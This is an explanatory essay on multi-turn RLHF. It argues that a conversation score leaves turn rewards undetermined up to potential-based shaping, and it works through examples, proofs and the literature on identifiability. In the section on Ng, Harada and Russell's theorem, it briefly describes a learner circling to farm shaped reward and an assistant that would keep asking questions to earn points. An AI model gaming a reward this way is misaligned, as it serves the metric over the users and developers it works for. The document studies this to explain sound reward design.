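# Why a conversation score does not determine the rewards of its turns

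## One score for a whole conversation, and why turn rewards are wanted

Chat assistants built on language models learn partly from feedback on their conversations. This feedback is often a conversation score, a single number that a rater, a judge model or a program gives to the whole exchange. Many training methods and diagnostic tools, however, use turn rewards. A turn reward is a number assigned to one assistant reply, given what came before it. Researchers use the term credit assignment for working out how much each action contributed to an overall outcome. One natural approach is to look for a decomposition, a set of turn rewards that add up to the conversation score in every conversation considered.

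Suppose a user asks an assistant how to get a stain out of a wool coat. The assistant asks what made the stain. The user says it was red wine, and the assistant recommends hot water, which would shrink the wool. The user objects, and the assistant's third reply gives a method that works. The user then rates the conversation 6 out of 10.

One way to divide the 6 is (2, 2, 2), an equal share for each reply. Another is (0, 0, 6), on the view that the user came for a working method and got it only at the end. A third is (5, -1, 2), which treats the opening question as the most helpful reply, the hot water as a mistake, and the correction as a smaller help. The hot-water reply counts as helpful, irrelevant or harmful depending on the split.

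All three splits satisfy the only condition that the rating imposes:

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = 6

This is one equation with three unknowns. Any values of r₁ and r₂ satisfy it if r₃ = 6 − r₁ − r₂, so two of the rewards are free. In a conversation of twenty turns, nineteen are free. Rating other conversations adds equations, but it also adds new replies with unknown rewards, so the ratings never fully determine the rewards.

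### How reinforcement learning treats a conversation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a model to make the kinds of reply people judge to be good more probable. Usually, the model writes one reply to one prompt and gets feedback on it immediately. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) extended the method to whole conversations in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. At each turn, the assistant has a history, which is the full transcript so far. The policy, here a language model, gives each possible reply a probability based on that history. The policy produces a reply, the user answers in a way the assistant does not control, and both messages become part of the history for the next turn.

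Each reply has a turn reward, and the model is trained to maximize the expected total of these rewards. The reward-to-go is the sum of turn rewards from the current turn to the end of the conversation. At the hot-water reply, it is 4, 6 or 1 under the three splits above.

The value of a history is the conversation score expected from there onward under a given policy. Suppose the assistant's conversations average 7 once it has learned about the red wine. The advantage of a reply is how much higher the expected score is with that reply than with the policy's average reply in the same history. If conversations in which the assistant then recommends hot water average 5, that reply has an advantage of −2. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines value as the expected sum of rewards from a given state onward, which is the same number when the whole score is given as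 one reward at the end.

A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards more. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set it to 1 in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* because conversations end after a limited number of turns. At 1, rewards don't shrink, so the total is their plain sum.

### Where conversation scores come from

The most direct source is a question put to the user afterwards. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, worked with 1,656 recorded conversations that lasted 31 minutes on average. Their conversation score was the answer to one survey item, which asked how positive or negative the participant had felt overall. They then trained a model to give each utterance a turn reward, choosing the rewards so that the squared gap between their sum and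 the survey answer was small on average. Nothing in that criterion depends on how the sum divides among the utterances. (They brought in a second signal, the listener's facial expression, to guide the division.)

Raters often find it easier to compare conversations than to score them, so a second source is a choice between two complete conversations that began from the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual model of such choices, calculates the probability of preferring one conversation from the difference between the two scores. Adding the same constant to the score of every conversation from one prompt therefore does not change any preference, so comparisons carry slightly less information than ratings.

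A judge model can replace the rater. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) gives a language model the full transcript and prompts it to estimate the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5, considering relevance, understanding of the user's intent, whether the user probably reached the goal, efficiency and politeness. The model is told to answer with one integer and no explanation.

A program can score some tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained an assistant to draft documents with a simulated user, they scored the draft with BLEU, an automatic measure of its overlap with a target text. Their other two tasks used judge models. In the tutoring task, a simulated student knows the whole maths problem and reveals it piece by piece, and the judge checks the answer. In the medical task, a wrong diagnosis gets 0, even if the questions leading up to it were sensible.

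These last tasks are scored at the end because there is nothing to check earlier; no diagnosis exists until the assistant makes one. Lang and colleagues give a reason that applies to conversation generally: the quality of a reply can depend on what happens later. A direct answer is usually better than a question, but a question may be better when the assistant lacks a fact it needs. A rater cannot know whether it was without seeing how the user responds and what the assistant does with the response. Their other example is a seller who names too high a price, which looks like a mistake on its own but may be a sound opening in a negotiation.

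This is a good argument against asking raters to judge each reply as it appears. It is weaker against having them read the finished transcript before judging each turn, because they have then seen the user's reaction, though not what would have followed a different reply. Cost is the more ordinary obstacle. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier project on mathematical reasoning that needed 800,000 human labels for individual steps.

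### What people do with turn rewards

Training papers most often give noise as the reason for wanting turn rewards. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a widely used algorithm, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, treats it as the baseline most new methods try to improve on. GRPO generates several attempts from the same prompt and gives every part of an attempt the same credit, which is the attempt's score minus the group's average (some versions also rescale it). If the coat conversation scores 6 in a group that averages 5, all three replies get +1, and the update makes the hot-water advice more probable.

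Over many conversations the error washes out, because conversations with that advice tend to score below similar conversations without it. But that takes many conversations. *RTPO* (2026), a paper on training agents over many turns, traces the trouble to a mixture of effects. Write R for the conversation score, h for the history and y for the reply, with E for an average. Then

R − E[R] = (E[R | h] − E[R]) + (E[R | h, y] − E[R | h]) + (R − E[R | h, y])

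The first bracket is the luck or skill that led to this history. The middle bracket is the advantage, which is the reply's own contribution. The last is the effect of whatever happened afterwards. With the invented averages above, the equation for the hot-water reply is 1 = 2 − 2 + 1. The reply gets a credit of +1 although its own contribution is −2, because it followed a good opening question and the recovery after it was better than usual.

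The size of this effect is less clear than the algebra. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse in a 100-turn task with a pass-or-fail score than in a single-turn one. But Zhang acknowledges elsewhere in the same survey that no multiplier based on length alone holds in general, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the updates for different actions correlate. The direction of the effect is plausible for long conversations, but the factor of 100 is unreliable.

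Outside training, turn scores help a system choose what to send. In an experiment in *MUSIC* (2025), a paper on reward models for conversations, the assistant writes 2, 4 or 8 candidate replies at each of three turns, and the one a reward model scores highest goes into the conversation. A score for the finished conversation would come too late to guide these choices. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses step scores to choose, but it picks the best of eight attempts at a task after an agent has completed them all.

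Developers also filter training data this way. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a filter for removing dialogues that drift off topic or repeat themselves. It relies partly on a score for each turn, averaged over the dialogue. Those scores come from the text rather than from anyone's rating, but turn rewards from a decomposition could be used the same way. They could also be used more selectively, to keep the good replies from a mediocre conversation in the training set.

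Turn scores are also wanted for diagnosis, where a person reads them. The judge in the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) scores single replies from 1 to 5 and gives a written reason. A score below 4 means the reply fell short of what this particular user would accept. For agents that carry out tasks, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) poses the problem of finding the decisive error, defined as the earliest step related to the failure, when each reference run is known only to have failed.

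Successes get the same treatment. *TRACE* (2026) describes a search agent that took four turns to correctly answer a question about two partner airlines, with turn credits of +6.39, +0.59, +0.10 and +0.05. The answer was the less obvious airline, and the first search found its careers page. A reader of these figures will conclude that the first search was responsible for the success and that the later turns added little.

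Turn-level schemes like these have quickly become common. Zhang's survey covers January 2024 to July 2026 and includes 56 methods that mainly address credit assignment. Of these, 31 are for agents that act over several turns, or for mixed settings. The label for the unit of credit includes the word "turn" in 21 of the 31, and in 15 it is the only unit named. Most of the 31 concern tool use, web search and similar tasks rather than conversation, and Zhang does not claim to have searched the literature systematically. Still, of the 42 papers the survey examines more closely, 32 describe methods designed around the lack of a reliable check on intermediate steps, so most methods in that sample score steps whose quality nobody can verify directly.

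### What more ratings would not settle

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Being unidentifiable is different from being hard to estimate.

Collecting more ratings reduces the noise in a conversation's score but does not determine the rewards of its turns. If a thousand users rate the coat conversation, some will give it a 5 and some an 8, and their average will be far more reliable than one person's 6. Using that average makes the right-hand side of the equation more accurate, but the left-hand side still has three unknowns.

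Rating more conversations would fix the problem of a small sample by showing, for instance, how conversations score when the assistant recommends cold water straight away. But even exact scores for every possible three-turn conversation would not determine the turn rewards. Given any set of turn rewards that fits those scores, we can add 4 to the reward of each opening reply that asks a question and subtract 4 from the third-turn reward in the same conversation. The new set is as legitimate as the old one, because a turn reward may depend on earlier turns. Both sets give every conversation the same total, so no further rating could decide between them. Yet asking a question first may earn less than answering directly under the old rewards and more under the new ones.

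The same difficulty arises throughout the field of learning rewards from data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that when two reward functions lead to the same preferences over whole sequences of behaviour, "no amount of preference data can distinguish them". They add that this need not matter, because data are sufficient for a given use if any two reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to the same result in that use.

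By that standard, the uses above fall into two groups. The ambiguity doesn't matter for training if the only goal is the best final policy, because every decomposition gives each policy the same expected total. It can still affect the speed and stability of training, which were the reasons for wanting turn rewards. Choosing among finished conversations by their totals is also safe, since the totals are the same under every decomposition. So is filtering whole dialogues by their average turn reward, but the turn rewards add no information there because their average is just the conversation score divided by the number of turns.

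The other uses depend on the value of each turn's reward. A system that picks the candidate reply with the highest turn reward gets no guidance at the opening turn from rewards of the (0, 0, 6) kind, because every opening reply gets a 0, while another decomposition of the same scores would rank the candidates. A filter that drops replies with negative rewards would remove the hot-water advice under (5, −1, 2) and keep it under (2, 2, 2). Diagnosis is affected most, because the turn rewards are its entire output. A developer who sees −1 beside the hot-water reply will look for a fault in it but would move on to the next transcript if the reward were 2, even though both rewards are equally consistent with the user's score of 6.

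## All the turn rewards that give the same conversation scores

A single rated conversation gives one equation for its turn rewards, so all but one of them can be chosen freely. Ratings determine a little more about the rewards when several conversations share a beginning.

Suppose the assistant replies only twice. It starts by either asking the user what made the stain or guessing. The user responds, always in the same way to the question and always in the same way to the guess. The assistant then gives a good or a poor answer, which ends the conversation. The four possible conversations have these scores:

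| | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asked | 10 | 4 |
| Assistant guessed | 7 | 1 |

There are six unknown turn rewards: one for asking, one for guessing, and four for the final answers, because a good answer may earn a different reward after a question than after a guess. In the equations below, the bar means "after".

r(ask) + r(good | ask) = 10
r(ask) + r(poor | ask) = 4
r(guess) + r(good | guess) = 7
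r(guess) + r(poor | guess) = 1

Pick any number a as the reward for asking and any number g as the reward for guessing. The other four rewards then have to be 10 − a, 4 − a, 7 − g and 1 − g. Nothing in the equations restricts a or g, so two numbers are free. Here are three of the infinitely many solutions:

| | Ask | Guess | Good after asking | Poor after asking | Good after guessing | Poor after guessing |
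|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, g = 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| a = 5, g = 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 6 | 0 |
| a = −2, g = 6 | −2 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 1 | −5 |

Asking looks 4 points better than guessing when a = 5 and g = 1, and 8 points worse when a = −2 and g = 6. But in every row, a good answer gets 6 points more than a poor one, whether the assistant opened by asking or guessing. The conversation scores determine this gap because the two conversations being compared differ only in their last reply.

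The table doesn't include an equal split because that would give asking a reward of 5 in the conversation that scored 10 and a reward of 2 in the conversation that scored 4. The assistant asked the same question after the same history both times, so the question can have only one turn reward. An equal split is always possible for a single conversation, but not always for a set of conversations that share turns.

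The top row puts the whole score on the last turn, and every other solution moves reward between turns. For example, setting a = 5 adds 5 to the question's reward and subtracts 5 from the reward of each answer that can follow it. Here a is the potential after asking, and g is the potential after guessing. The first turn's reward rises by the potential after that turn, and the last turn's reward falls by the same amount because the potential is zero at the end of the conversation.

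### Why there are no other solutions

The same thing happens in conversations of any length, with any number of possible replies. We can show this by drawing all the conversations that could follow one prompt as a tree. The root is the first history. Each branch is one turn, made up of the assistant's reply and the user's response, and leads to the next history or to an ending. Each history has only one past, so exactly one path leads to it from the root. We assume that every conversation ends after a finite number of turns.

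Let r and r′ be two decompositions that give the same total for every conversation. For each turn, let d = r′ − r be the difference between its two rewards. For each history h, let Φ(h) be the sum of these differences along the path from the root to h.

At the root there is nothing to add, so Φ = 0. At an ending, Φ is the difference between the two totals for that conversation. The totals agree, so Φ = 0 there too. In between, suppose a turn leads from h to h′. The path to h′ is the path to h plus that one turn, so Φ(h′) = Φ(h) + d. Rearranged, this is

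r′ = r + Φ(h′) − Φ(h)

which is potential-based shaping. Any change to the turn rewards that keeps every conversation score is therefore a shaping, with a potential of zero at the start and at every ending.

The converse is also true. Choose any Φ that is zero at the start and at the endings, and add Φ(h′) − Φ(h) to each turn reward. Over a conversation that passes through h₀, h₁, …, h_T, the additions come to

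(Φ(h₁) − Φ(h₀)) + (Φ(h₂) − Φ(h₁)) + … + (Φ(h_T) − Φ(h_{T−1})) = Φ(h_T) − Φ(h₀) = 0

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last potentials are left, and both are zero.

### Counting the free numbers

Φ can take any value at each unfinished history except the first, so there is one free number for each of those histories. Counting equations gives the same answer. A tree with n unfinished histories and m endings has n + m − 1 turns, each with an unknown reward, and m equations, one for each ending. The equations are independent because the last turn of each conversation appears in no other conversation's equation, so n − 1 numbers are free. In the running example, n is 3 and m is 4, which gives six unknowns, four equations and two free numbers.

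For any conversation scores, we can choose any rewards for all the turns except the last one of each conversation, then set the last turns' rewards so that the totals match the scores. With ten possible branches at each of five turns, there are 100,000 different conversations and 11,110 turns that are not final. Even if we knew the exact scores of all 100,000 conversations, each of those 11,110 turns could still have any reward.

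The count is slightly more complicated when the user is less predictable. Suppose the user may respond to the question with either "red wine" or "no idea", so that the same question leads to two histories. If their potentials differ, the reward for asking depends on what the user says next. So if a turn's reward can depend only on the reply and what came before it, the two histories must share a potential. This leaves fewer free numbers, one for each non-final reply instead of one for each later unfinished history. Skalse and colleagues describe the same effect in their more general model, where fewer shapings are available when rewards cannot depend on the next state, but usually some remain. The restriction removes none of them if the action determines the next state, as in the running example.

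The choice of turn rewards narrows further if the user sometimes leaves right after the question and rates the conversation then. The score for that partial conversation is the reward for asking, and the reward must be the same when the conversation continues, because it can't depend on whether the user is about to leave.

### Why "the rewards sum to the score" is not an assumption

Any conversation score can be written as a sum of turn rewards if those rewards may depend on the whole history. One way is to give the last turn the conversation score and every other turn 0. This works for any scoring rule because the last turn's reward can depend on everything in the transcript. For example, if a rater takes off 3 points whenever the assistant makes the same joke twice, the last turn's reward can be 3 points lower in conversations with a repeated joke.

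Putting the whole score at the end is also common practice. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes how standard RLHF trains a reward model on whole responses and then applies its score at the final token, which marks the end of the response. Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. Earlier tokens receive only a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

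Some papers nevertheless state the sum as a condition. A theorem in *TIS-DPO* (2024) and a lemma in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) both begin by supposing that the reward r for a response y to a prompt x has the form

r(x, y) = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R([x, y^{<t}], yᵗ)

Here yᵗ is the token at position t, y^{<t} is everything in the response before it, and γ is the discount factor. Any r has this form if a marker closes each response, because R takes the entire preceding text as input. R can be 0 at every token before the last and r(x, y)/γᵀ⁻¹ at the last, where T is the length of the response. Both results therefore cover more rewards than their wording suggests.

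*RUDDER* (2018) is more explicit about what its rewards may depend on. In the processes it studies, the next state depends only on the current state and action, but the reward may depend on more of the past. Two such processes are strictly return-equivalent if they have the same expected total reward for every episode and every policy. Moving a delayed reward to earlier steps produces an equivalent process, but the paper says the redistribution it considers optimal generally breaks the Markov assumption that rewards depend only on the current state and action.

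The existence of a conversation score is itself an assumption, at least when the data are comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses to one prompt. Two thirds of the pooled judgments prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each of these preferences implies a score difference of log 2. Score differences around a cycle must add up to 0, but these add up to 3 log 2, so no set of scores fits and there is nothing to decompose into turn rewards. When scores do exist, they can be written as sums of turn rewards without any further assumption. Limiting what a turn reward may depend on does add an assumption, for example that a good answer earns the same reward after a question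 as after a guess.

### What comparisons and rankings leave open

Skalse and colleagues proved matching results for the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The exact total for every sequence of behaviour that can occur from a starting state determines the reward function up to shaping with a potential of zero at the start. The rewards of steps that can never occur can also take any value, because they never enter a total.

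Comparisons between conversations narrow down the turn rewards slightly less than scores do, because they don't fix the overall level of the scores. Skalse and colleagues show that with unlimited noisy comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the potential at the start can be any constant, not just zero. The running example then has three free numbers: a, g and that constant.

Their theorem allows comparisons between behaviours with different starting points, so one constant applies to all of them. Comparisons within a single prompt don't link its scores to those of other prompts, so each prompt has its own constant.

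Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar count for the problem of inferring rewards from how an agent behaves. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk unknown rewards, but the agent's policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. Noisy comparisons of conversations from one prompt likewise leave one free number for each unfinished history, including the first. Exact scores leave one fewer because they fix the overall level.

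Noisy choices reveal more about the scores than rankings without noise do. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters make more mistakes when two scores are close, so the frequency of their mistakes reveals the size of the gap. This works only as well as the model describes the raters, and Skalse and colleagues caution that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the gap. Raters who never made a mistake would reveal only the order: ask-good, guess-good, ask-poor, guess-poor. Changing the score of ask-good from 10 to 100 would keep that order but widen the gap between a good and a poor answer after asking from 6 to 96, while the gap after guessing would still be 6.

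Skalse and colleagues identify only some of the reward changes that preserve a ranking. Any shaping with a constant starting potential preserves it, and so does multiplying all rewards by a positive number. They note that other changes also preserve it in at least some environments. The change from 10 to 100 is one of these other changes, since no combination of shaping and rescaling could widen one gap without widening the other.

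Choices between gambles would recover the spacing between scores. Suppose a rater can have guess-good for certain, or a coin toss between ask-good and ask-poor. With the original scores, the coin toss averages 7, the same as guess-good, so the rater should be indifferent. With 100 in place of 10, the rater should take the coin toss. If raters go by expected score, Skalse and colleagues show that preferences of this kind determine the step rewards exactly, up to shaping with a constant starting potential, positive rescaling and changes to impossible steps. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that shaping and positive rescaling of the step rewards correspond exactly to multiplying the total by a positive number and adding a constant.

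These theorems don't directly cover ordinary conversations, because they assume behaviour that continues forever and a discount factor γ strictly below 1. Over n steps, shaping changes the discounted total by γⁿ times the last potential, minus the first potential. The proof needs γ below 1 so that the term with the last potential shrinks to zero as n grows. When a conversation ends, the potential at the ending is already zero, so the tree proof works without a discount. Rafailov and colleagues note that RLHF typically doesn't use one. They also define two token rewards as equivalent when they differ by an undiscounted change of potential, which is the same formula as for the tree.

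Otherwise the two arguments are similar. The tree proof defines Φ(h) by adding up the differences before h. Skalse and colleagues define their potential as the gap between the two reward-to-go totals after a state, and show that this gap is the same for every continuation. When the whole-conversation totals agree, any difference between the two decompositions so far must be cancelled by an opposite difference later, so the two definitions give the same number.

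### When transcripts share almost no history

So far, every possible conversation has had a known score, but real data include scores for only a small fraction of them. Two users may open with the same sentence, but their transcripts will almost certainly differ after an exchange or two, and once they differ they share no more branches.

Suppose the only rated transcripts in the running example are ask-good, with 10, and guess-poor, with 1. The scores no longer determine even the 6-point gap between a good and a poor answer, because the two rated conversations differ in more than the last reply. If each of the 1,656 conversations that Lee and colleagues used had fifty turns, and no two conversations shared a turn, there would be 82,800 unknown rewards, of which 81,144 could take any value without changing the scores.

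A training program still produces a definite number for every turn, so something other than the scores has to determine it. Suppose the model is a table of the six rewards. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the rewards in small steps to reduce the squared error in the scores, and here it ends at the solution closest to the starting values. If all six rewards start at 0 and all four scores are available, it gives about 4.67 for asking and 2.67 for guessing. If the reward for guessing starts at 9 instead, it gives about 4.67 for asking and 5.67 for guessing. Both tables fit the four scores perfectly, but asking has the higher reward in the first and guessing has the higher reward in the second.

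With only the two rated transcripts, the table that starts at 0 splits each score equally, giving 5 and 5 for ask-good and 0.5 and 0.5 for guess-poor. The equal split comes from the starting values and the training method, not from an assumption of equal credit. The two unrated answers stay at 0, so after a guess, a good answer gets 0 and a poor one gets 0.5, even though the good answer should get more.

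A neural network doesn't store a separate reward for each turn, so when training raises the reward of one reply, it also changes the rewards of replies that the network represents similarly. This lets the network estimate rewards for text it wasn't trained on, and would probably avoid the silly result about good and poor answers. But it also makes the division of credit depend on which turns the network represents similarly, its starting weights and the details of training. Machine-learning researchers call such tendencies inductive bias. Skalse and colleagues expect a learned reward to depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias when it is used in an environment whose reachable states are very different from those in training. The rewards of turns in the middle of a conversation depend on it in a similar way even when the environment stays the same, because scoring more whole conversations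 doesn't constrain those rewards individually.

Comparing a model's summed rewards with the scores of new conversations doesn't expose the problem, because it checks only the totals. Two models could predict every held-out score equally well and still assign different rewards to every turn before the last.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most reward-learning methods, including popular ones, in effect pick an arbitrary reward from the set that fits the feedback and treat it as the true one. They object that nothing justifies the pick and that users get no estimate of how wrong it could be. They propose choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit. Their model has a fixed number of steps and no discount, so it suits conversations well.

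It does need limits on the rewards, because otherwise the worst case is unlimited. Lazzati and Metelli keep each reward between 0 and 1. The equivalent in the running example might be to keep every turn reward between 0 and 10, which means asking must earn between 0 and 4, and guessing between 0 and 1. If the goal is to get as close as possible to the true rewards, the safest choice is the middle of each range, 2 for asking and 0.5 for guessing. But a lower limit of 0 also means that no reply can count as harmful. Allowing rewards from −10 to 10 widens the ranges to 0 to 10 for asking and −3 to 10 for guessing, and moves the middles to 5 and 3.5. The method is a sensible way to handle ignorance and shows how large the error could be, but its answer for any single turn depends largely on the limits.

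## The view that the choice does not matter for the best policy

A developer who only wants the best possible assistant has a good reason to ignore how a conversation's score is divided among its turns. The division never changes the conversation's total reward, and reinforcement learning maximizes the expected total.

### Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell asked which extra rewards can guide a learner without changing which behaviour is best for it. Carelessly chosen rewards do change this. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, Klassen (2016) quotes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away. The learner rode in circles around the starting point because part of each lap took it towards the goal and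 earned the reward. An assistant that earned a point for every clarifying question would have a similar incentive to keep asking.

Potential-based shaping instead adds an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is the potential of a state. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. Without a discount, the potentials cancel over a full lap, so riding in circles earns nothing extra. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace an earlier version of the result to Porteus in 1975.

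For conversations without a discount, the proof takes a few lines. Let S(c) be the score of conversation c, and let P(c) be the probability that it occurs under a given policy. The expected total of the turn rewards is

Σ P(c) × (r₁ + … + r_T) = Σ P(c) × S(c)

where both sums run over all possible conversations. The right-hand side contains no turn rewards, so every decomposition gives a policy the same expected total. The policy with the highest total is therefore the same too.

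The argument also works from the middle of a conversation. At history h, the rewards so far and the reward-to-go add up to the score. Switching decompositions raises the rewards so far by Φ(h), so it must lower the reward-to-go by Φ(h). This reduction is the same whichever reply comes next, so the best reply does not change.

In the running example, suppose the assistant asks half the time and gives a good answer half the time. Its expected total is 5.5 under all three solutions in the earlier table.

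However the score is divided among turns, the best policy stays the same, and so do the ranking of all policies and the gaps between them. Skalse and colleagues point out that keeping these the same may matter, because practical training often stops short of the best policy. Adding a penalty for moving away from a reference policy doesn't change these results, since the penalty depends on reply probabilities and not on how the score is divided.

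Klassen lists two conditions for the undiscounted theorem. The process must be certain to end under every policy, and the potential must be zero at the end. Conversations of limited length meet the first condition, and decompositions of the same scores meet the second.

Many changes to the rewards alter the totals but also leave the best policy the same. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) describes the potential form as both necessary and sufficient for keeping the optimal policy. It is necessary only if the extra reward has to keep the optimal policy across a whole range of tasks. The course notes call the converse partial for the related reason that its proof assumes a lot about which state changes are possible. In a single known task, other changes can keep the best policy too. If asking earned 100, guessing 0, any good answer 1 and any poor answer 0, the totals would be badly wrong,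 but the best policy would still be to ask and then answer well.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of most kinds of reward data is harmless if the only aim is to find an optimal policy for the same environment. The main exception is rankings without noise, which don't show how much better one outcome is than another. The assistant needs that information when it has to weigh uncertain outcomes.

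### The same indifference in policy-gradient training

Developers cannot compare all possible policies, so they improve one step by step. Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, sample conversations and adjust the model's parameters to make replies with good results more probable. The average adjustment is

g = E[Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ)]

where Gₜ is the reward-to-go at turn t, π(yₜ | hₜ) is the probability of the reply, and ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that probability.

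A different decomposition replaces Gₜ with Gₜ − Φ(hₜ). Within one history, Φ(h) is the same for every reply, so its average effect is Φ(h) multiplied by

Σ π(y | h) ∇ log π(y | h) = Σ ∇π(y | h) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible replies. The probabilities of these replies always add up to 1, so the changes in the probabilities must cancel. Researchers call this kind of subtracted number a baseline. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove that a baseline can depend on anything that happened before the reply without biasing the update. They also show that shaping leaves every advantage unchanged, because it lowers both the expected reward-to-go after each reply and the average over replies by Φ(h).

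Suppose the assistant has asked its question and gives a good answer half the time, and that one parameter controls the odds. At even odds, the direction term is ½ for a good answer and −½ for a poor one. With the whole score on the last turn, the rewards for the two answers are 10 and 4, and the average adjustment is

½ × 10 × ½ − ½ × 4 × ½ = 1.5

Giving the question a reward of 5 reduces the answers' rewards to 5 and −1. The average adjustment is still 1.5.

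Ordinary GRPO avoids the question altogether, because turn rewards never enter its calculation.

### Whether turn labels would save data

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives the best theoretical reply to the objection that learning from totals alone takes far more data than learning from turn rewards. In its setting, a fixed policy has already collected n sequences of behaviour, each with only a total reward. The method fits step rewards to half of the data by minimizing the squared gap between their sum and the total. It then uses the fitted rewards to label each step in the other half, and any algorithm that needs step rewards can learn from the labelled data.

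The guarantee depends on coverage, which is how well the collected data represent what a new policy would do. Each pair of a state and an action has a ratio, which is the probability that the new policy reaches that state and takes that action, divided by the same probability under the old policy. The coverage coefficient C is the largest of these ratios. If the new policy reaches a state and asks a question there 90% of the time, and the old policy did so 10% of the time, the ratio for that pair is 9. If the old policy never did so, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

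Let H be the number of steps, and suppose that totals lie between 0 and 1 and that the true reward function is one of K candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in a new policy's estimated expected total is at most a constant times

H^{3/2} √(C log(K/δ) / n)

The number of sequences needed therefore grows in proportion to C, as it does for standard methods that use every step's reward. Step labels can still help, but by no more than a factor polynomial in H. That factor can be large. If conversations grow from 5 turns to 20, n must grow 64-fold to keep the bound the same. Jia and colleagues also prove a version for Bradley-Terry comparisons, with an extra factor of V e^{2V}, where V is the range of the scores. This factor is about 110,000 at V = 5.

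The bound limits the error in a policy's expected total reward, but not the error in the reward of any one step. Jia and colleagues say that large step errors can cancel. If the fitted reward for asking is 5 too high and the reward for each of the two possible answers that follow is 5 too low, the total error is zero.

Their proof shows which errors are compatible with accurate totals. If sequences reach the same state by many routes and the accumulated error differs between routes, later errors cannot cancel all of it, and some totals will be wrong. So if the totals are accurate, the accumulated error at a frequently visited state must be nearly the same across routes. This shared error is an approximate potential, and the data do not determine its value.

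The argument is weaker for conversations, because a state that contains the full transcript can be reached in only one way. Jia and colleagues note that when states contain everything so far, as in token-by-token training of language models, their coefficient is essentially the same as the coefficient for whole sequences. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to give each reply in a particular twenty-turn conversation, the ratio for that conversation is 2²⁰. The guarantee then requires about a million times as much data as it would with C = 1. A shorter description of the state could avoid this, but only if it includes everything the true rewards depend on.

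Jia and colleagues suspect that if step labels do better in practice, the cause is a limitation of the algorithms. That is plausible, but it is also the weak point of the view that the choice doesn't matter, because practical algorithms differ from the exact calculation in several ways.

### Where training departs from the proof

Discounting makes the timing of a reward matter. Suppose one conversation scores 10 and another scores 9.5, with the whole reward given on turn two in the first and on turn one in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 10 is discounted to 9, so the second conversation ranks higher. If both rewards were given on turn one, the first would rank higher.

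In the running example, moving a point from the last turn to the first adds only 0.1 to the discounted total. Guessing and answering well beats asking and answering well only if the reward for guessing exceeds the reward for asking by more than 27. The choice of rewards can more easily change the best policy in longer conversations, because a point on the twentieth turn counts only 0.135 times as much as one on the first.

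Moving reward with the discounted formula, γΦ(h′) − Φ(h), would preserve the discounted total, but the rewards would no longer add up to the conversation score. A developer therefore has to choose which total to preserve. Schulman and colleagues aim for the undiscounted total and use a discount only to reduce noise, though they acknowledge that this biases the update even when every value estimate is perfect. By their rule of thumb, a discount factor γ removes effects much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away, which is ten turns when γ is 0.9.

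The baseline argument applies to the reward-to-go, so it does not justify using a single turn's reward as the advantage. In the running example, suppose asking earns 0 and guessing earns 5. To preserve all four totals, the remaining rewards must be 10 and 4 after asking, and 2 and −4 after guessing. A learner that considers only the current turn's reward prefers guessing, even though the best possible total is 10 after asking and 7 after guessing.

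A learner that looks further ahead still has this problem if the conversation continues past the point where it stops counting rewards. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study what can be inferred about rewards from behaviour, including the behaviour of agents with this kind of limited planning. They find that we generally can't learn enough about such an agent's rewards by watching it to identify the policy that is really best. For example, if we see the one-turn learner guess, we learn that guessing has the higher immediate reward, but not whether asking leads to a higher total.

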